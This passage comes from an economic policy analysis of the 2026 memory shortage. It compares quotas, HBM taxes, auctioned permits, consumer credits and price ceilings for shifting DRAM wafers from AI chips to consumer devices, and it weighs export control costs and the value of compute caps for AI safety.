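The assumed elasticities may be too high. The contract price of DDR5 rose to 5.5 times its earlier level in under a year, yet phone shipments fell by only 22%, and IDC expects PC shipments to fall by 14% in 2026. If price alone explained those falls, the elasticity would be around 0.1 to 0.15. At 0.15, moving 5 wafers would cut the price of consumer memory by 54% and save about $160 on a laptop. But many buyers have not yet faced the full increase, because manufacturers have still been using older stock. CSIS also says retailers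 worry that shoppers will replace electronics less often if prices keep rising. Demand is therefore probably more elastic over a few years than it looks now, and the price cut would shrink over time.

The relative value of the wafers matters even more. In the earlier price comparison, the wafer capacity for one gigabit of HBM could instead make DDR5 worth $9, while the HBM4 would sell for at most $5.50. At those prices, the last HBM wafer is worth about 0.6 times as much as the last consumer wafer, so moving some wafers from HBM to consumer memory would increase the total value of the world's memory.

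However, the price of HBM may understate its value. If HBM supply limits how many AI chips Nvidia can make, each extra gigabyte also earns Nvidia a profit. Suppose a B300 sells for $40,000. At the 75% gross margin Nvidia (2026) reported in May, it brings in $30,000 of gross profit, or about $104 for each of its 288 GB. Adding $44, the top of TrendForce's price range for a gigabyte of HBM4, gives $148. The 3 GB of DDR5 that could have been made instead would sell for $72. An HBM wafer would then be worth about twice as much as a consumer one.

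| Value of the last HBM wafer, compared with the last consumer wafer | Net effect of moving 5 wafers, over a year |
|---|---|
| 0.6 times as much (HBM4 at its contract price) | gain of $4–10 billion |
| the same | loss of $7–15 billion |
| twice as much (including Nvidia's profit) | loss of $53–67 billion |

The highest estimate of the loss is probably too high for 2026, because packaging and substrates are also scarce, and extra HBM does not help if no one can package it. The lowest estimate is probably too low, because cloud companies are willing to pay much more for AI chips than the chips cost to make. A government would need to know which component was limiting production before it could estimate what a rule would cost.

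### Taxes, permits, credits and ceilings

A tax on HBM could move the same 5 wafers as a quota by making HBM less profitable to produce. The tax would have to equal the price gap, which is 36% of a wafer's original price at an elasticity of 1 and 77% at 0.5. It would raise $56–119 billion a year worldwide. HBM buyers would pay the same higher price as under the quota, but the government would receive the rent. Memory makers would lose $56–105 billion because they would earn less on every wafer.

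Officials would have to estimate elasticity to set the tax. If they assumed it was 1 when it was really 0.5, the tax would move about 2.6 wafers instead of 5. With the opposite mistake, it would move about 9, more than a third of all HBM production.

An auction avoids this problem. The government would issue permits for 20 wafers of HBM, sell them to the highest bidders and let the bids set the price. In the model, the auction raises as much money as the tax. But a company as rich as Nvidia might buy permits partly to keep them from rivals, so the government would need to limit how many each buyer could hold.

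A tax or permit that covers only HBM has a serious weakness, because makers could use the freed wafers for server memory instead of consumer devices. If server and consumer buyers responded equally to price, consumer devices would get only 2.7 of the 5 wafers. For consumer devices to get 5, the rule would have to take more than 9 from HBM, or officials would have to reserve the freed wafers for those devices.

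It also matters which country collects the tax. South Korea could tax most HBM at the factory. The United States could tax imported AI chips. That would affect most buyers if 김, the chief strategy officer of the research firm TechInsights, is right that 97% of HBM demand in 2026 will come from the United States. American cloud companies could respond by building more data centres abroad. Washington did not intend either of its recent charges on AI chips to shift memory to consumers. The 25% tariff exempts American data centres, and a 2025 plan to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's proceeds from certain chip sales to China had not become a regulation when Fortune (2025) reported on it in August.

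The tax credit that SEMI suggested for electronics buyers would be a very expensive way to move wafers from AI to consumers. The credit would have to be large enough for consumers to outbid AI companies, and the government would pay it on all 45 consumer wafers, including the 40 that consumers would have bought anyway. It would cost $125–268 billion a year worldwide, and in the less elastic case it would raise memory makers' revenue by slightly more than it cost. One country could offer the credit for less, but some of the extra memory would come from shoppers elsewhere.

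A price ceiling on consumer memory would leave consumers with less of it, the opposite of what its supporters want. At 79% of the old price, consumers would want 45 wafers, but makers would have a reason to supply fewer than 40 and sell the rest to data centres. Some buyers would get cheap memory, which they could resell, and others would get none. *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* (2022) analyses an example in which shortages leave goods with the wrong buyers. In that example, the best fixed price is always above the price at which supply and demand would be expected to meet, which is a strong argument against a ceiling.

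A ceiling on the price of HBM could lead memory makers to move wafers to consumer DRAM by choice, if they could earn no more from HBM than from consumer DRAM. But AI companies would pay less than before for the HBM they still received. As a group, they would end up slightly better off, at the memory makers' expense.

| Method | Government budget, per year | Who keeps the scarcity rent | What officials must know | Main leak |
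|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | little effect | memory makers, or Nvidia under fixed-price contracts | wafers made for each product | freed wafers go to servers |
| Tax on HBM | gains $56–119 billion | government | how buyers respond to price | freed wafers go to servers |
| Auctioned permits | gains $56–119 billion | government | wafers made for each product | freed wafers go to servers |
| Consumer tax credit | loses $125–268 billion | memory makers | how buyers respond, and who the final buyer is | resale, or servers sold as PCs |
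| Ceiling on HBM prices | little effect | AI companies that obtain chips | the terms of private contracts | side payments |

### When a quota beats a tax

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should set an amount and when it should set a price. With perfect information, both produce the same result, but they differ when the regulator is wrong about costs. A quota fixes the amount, even if it turns out to be very expensive, while a tax fixes the cost of the last unit and leaves the amount uncertain.

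Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures how uncertain officials are about the cost of one more unit, and C″ is how quickly that cost rises. B″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because the benefit falls. If the benefit falls faster than the cost rises, Δ is negative and a quota is better. The formula leaves out officials' uncertainty about the benefit because it harms both methods equally.

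For memory, the relevant benefit is whatever the market ignores, such as keeping ambulances in production or slowing a dangerous technology. The cost is the market value lost by moving wafers. Suppose officials' estimates of that cost are typically wrong by 30% of a wafer's price. If each extra wafer brings the same public benefit, a tax is better than a quota by about $2–5 billion a year in the 100-wafer example. If the benefit falls twice as fast as the cost rises, a quota is better by the same amount. This difference is small compared with the $56–119 billion of scarcity rent, so deciding who should receive the rent matters more than choosing between a tax and a quota.

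For cheap phones, a tax or auction looks better than a guaranteed quantity, because there is no sudden point at which one more phone stops being useful. For carmakers and medical device makers, a guaranteed quantity makes more sense than a tax that might leave them a little short. Weitzman describes factories that run short of a special ball bearing and have to leave other parts and machines idle, so the shortage costs far more than the bearings. A missing memory chip can hold up a car in the same way, and Tews lists Tesla among the companies that expect a lack of DRAM to limit production.

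The guarantees should probably also be separate rather than tradable. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's model, finds that tradable quotas are never the most efficient choice when the benefits of the goods are independent of one another. Extra memory for a carmaker does not make up for a hospital's shortage, so letting one buy the other's share could defeat the purpose of the guarantees.

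Whether a quota or a tax is the better way to limit compute for AI safety depends on how the danger grows. If risk rises sharply above some amount of compute, a quota is better, because even a small overshoot could be disastrous. If risk rises steadily, a tax could work. But companies will also pay more for chips as AI becomes more powerful, which is when the danger is likely to be greater, so a fixed tax would restrain them less as the need for restraint grew. Weitzman shows that this kind of link between the costs and benefits of a limit favours quotas.

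A tax lets the manufacturer with the lowest HBM yields cut back most, while an equal quota would make all of them cut back alike. This advantage grows with the number of independent producers, so it is modest for three companies that use similar technology. The choice between a tax and a quota hardly affects total memory output in the short run, because factories are already full and Weitzman finds that prices and quantities have nearly the same effect when capacity is fixed.

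### Would manufacturers build less?

SEMI's warning about intervention refers to prolonging "the demand downturn", although demand in this market far exceeds supply. SEMI does not say outright that a rule would stop companies building factories, but that is the obvious reading. The argument is reasonable, because companies invest when they expect high prices, and a government that lowers prices once may do it again.

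A temporary rule would not make memory unprofitable. Micron's gross margin was 87% in its latest quarter, so $100 of sales cost it about $13 to produce. If prices fell by 21%, the same chips would sell for $79 and the margin would still be above 83%. The decision to build a new factory depends on the price its owner expects in 2029 or 2030, and a rule that looked permanent could affect that expectation.

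*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that US suppliers lost revenue and cut jobs after export controls restricted their Chinese customers, but did not significantly reduce capital spending. Those controls took away particular customers and did not limit prices, so the result is only loosely relevant to memory. But it suggests that companies keep investing after a bad regulatory surprise if they still expect demand to grow.

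Gluts have done much more damage to investment. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. It lost $5.8 billion and cut its capital spending by about 40%. SK Hynix had already announced that it would cut capital spending by more than half for 2023. No allocation rule caused these losses or cuts. Manufacturers also hold back supply by choice, and IDC (2026) partly blames the current shortage on their "deliberate supply discipline".

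So far, talk of intervention in 2026 does not seem to have discouraged investment. SEMI expects memory makers' spending on equipment for the most common wafer size to rise from $52 billion in 2026 to $57 billion in 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to invest 800 trillion won in four memory factories in south-western Korea, as part of a project that the South Korean government announced in June, according to the Korean news site iNews24. But no government has yet imposed a rule, so we cannot tell from these plans how companies would react to one.

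In the example, the rule would leave consumers worse off if it deterred more than a quarter of the planned expansion in DRAM capacity. Counterpoint Research forecasts a 50% increase in capacity over 2026–28, which would add 50 wafers. If consumer devices received 40% of new output, as they do of existing output, losing 12.5 of the 50 would take 5 from them, cancelling their gain from the rule. Deterring that much expansion seems unlikely for a rule lasting a year, but quite possible if the rule cancelled the long-term contracts that manufacturers relied on when they decided to build.

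A government could leave those contracts alone and take the 5 wafers from uncommitted output. Customers have committed to more than 75% of Micron's production for 2027. If the same share applied to all 100 wafers, fewer than 25 would be uncommitted, and the rule would need more than a fifth of them. But most HBM is under contract, so the wafers might have to come from memory for servers instead.

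### A rule that outlasts the shortage

The shortage might also end while the rule stays in force. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that a rally in memory shares had stalled over this possibility. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the real danger may come only when the new factories start up. Counterpoint also warns of double ordering, in which customers order more than they need. If that is happening, demand could drop quickly once they feel sure of their supply.

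In late 2026 investors became less sure that the shortage would last, but it was clearly not over. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, however, and a fall in them does not make more memory available. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, found in November that tight DRAM supply had sharply raised graphics card prices. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

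If spending on AI collapsed, some rules would do little harm. If HBM buyers wanted only 15 wafers, a cap of 20 would no longer restrict them, and the price of an auctioned permit would fall to zero. But a tax on HBM would keep shifting wafers to a consumer market that already had too much memory, and a consumer credit would keep costing money after prices had fallen.

Caps are riskier if new factories end the consumer shortage while AI demand stays strong. With 150 wafers in 2028 and the same split as today, HBM would use 37.5. A cap still set at 20 would cut that by almost half, and phone makers would hardly benefit because they would already have enough memory. Officials could avoid this by having the rule end automatically, for example after the DDR5 contract price had stayed below a set level for two quarters. A fixed end date is simpler but could come too early, because IDC expects some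 kinds of memory to remain scarce beyond 2027.

A cap for AI safety should not end when memory becomes cheap, since its purpose has nothing to do with phone prices. This is a good reason to address safety and consumer prices in separate laws.

### What export controls have cost

Export controls are the only chip rules with a long record of measured costs. The clearest case began on 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had agreed to buy. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia expected to lose another $8 billion of revenue in the next quarter.

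The revenue loss over those two quarters was therefore about $10.5 billion. The separate $4.5 billion charge mostly reflects the sudden change, because Nvidia had made the H20 for China and had few other buyers. Fortune reports that sales of H20 stock outside China brought only a $180 million benefit in the next quarter. More notice would have reduced the waste, but it would also have given Chinese companies time to stock up.

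*NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025) reports that Nvidia's managers believed the Chinese market they had lost was worth $50 billion. Even so, the company's quarterly revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the charge to $115.8 billion eighteen months later. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, it can sell the chips China may not have to other buyers, so export controls cost it unusually little during a shortage and will cost it more once supply catches up.

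Other suppliers have found it harder to replace Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues studied 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which the US government restricted a Chinese customer of an American company. In the weeks after the announcement, shares in the 156 affected suppliers fell about 2.5% more than general market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

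The researchers also compared the accounts of 126 affected suppliers with those of other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. In the three years after a restriction, the affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower and their employment 6.6% lower. Their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent them less, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods. The suppliers also stopped selling to some Chinese companies that the government had not restricted, perhaps because they feared those companies would resell the goods. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

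These figures measure harm to American companies, not to the country as a whole. A fall in share prices partly reflects investors' expectations at the time, which may be wrong. In most of the sample, which predates the AI boom, a supplier that lost a Chinese customer did not have a long queue of other buyers. Some of the harm did spread to ordinary investors. In a separate study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

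No comparable total exists for the cost of compliance, but paperwork is probably a small part of it. BIS expects 100 extra applications a year under the H200 rule. If each took 500 hours of work at $200 an hour, the annual cost would be $10 million. Delays are likely to cost more, because a chip loses value while its licence is pending, and the November rule has already held up billions of dollars in loans for Asian data centres.

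### What the benefits would have to be worth

The model estimates that consumers would gain $36–69 billion a year. Other groups would lose more than that, so a rule would reduce total wealth unless the last HBM wafer was worth less than a consumer wafer. But people may reasonably care more about the buyer of a $150 phone than about a cloud company's shareholders. If wafers are worth the same in both uses, the rule is worthwhile for anyone who values a dollar to consumers at least about 20% more than a dollar to AI companies and memory makers. If HBM wafers are worth twice as much, a dollar to consumers would have to count for 2 to 2.5 times as much. Many people who use AI services also buy phones, so they would pay for part of their own savings.

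Supporters of export controls claim a different benefit, which is keeping advanced computing from China's armed forces. Nobody has put a convincing price on that. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by other economists in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could make the United States better off overall, despite the harm to its companies. But their own results suggest this benefit is limited, because restricted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and companies in allied countries that already supplied them earned more revenue.

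Moving HBM to consumer devices would not by itself improve national security. Almost all HBM demand comes from the United States, so most of the AI chips that went unbuilt would have gone to American companies. A government that wanted both cheaper phones and a bigger lead over China would have to choose between them or cut China's supply first.

Cutting the supply of new chips by 20% would give researchers little extra time to make AI safe. Nvidia's revenue grew by 103% in the past year. If chip production grew at the same rate, a 20% cut would delay it by about four months. If the cut cost $60 billion a year and an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the cut would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points a year to be worthwhile. People who share the AI Futures Project's fears might think a four-month delay could do that, if researchers used the time well.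 Limits on how companies use their chips could slow AI research much more, and would leave the chips available to customers.
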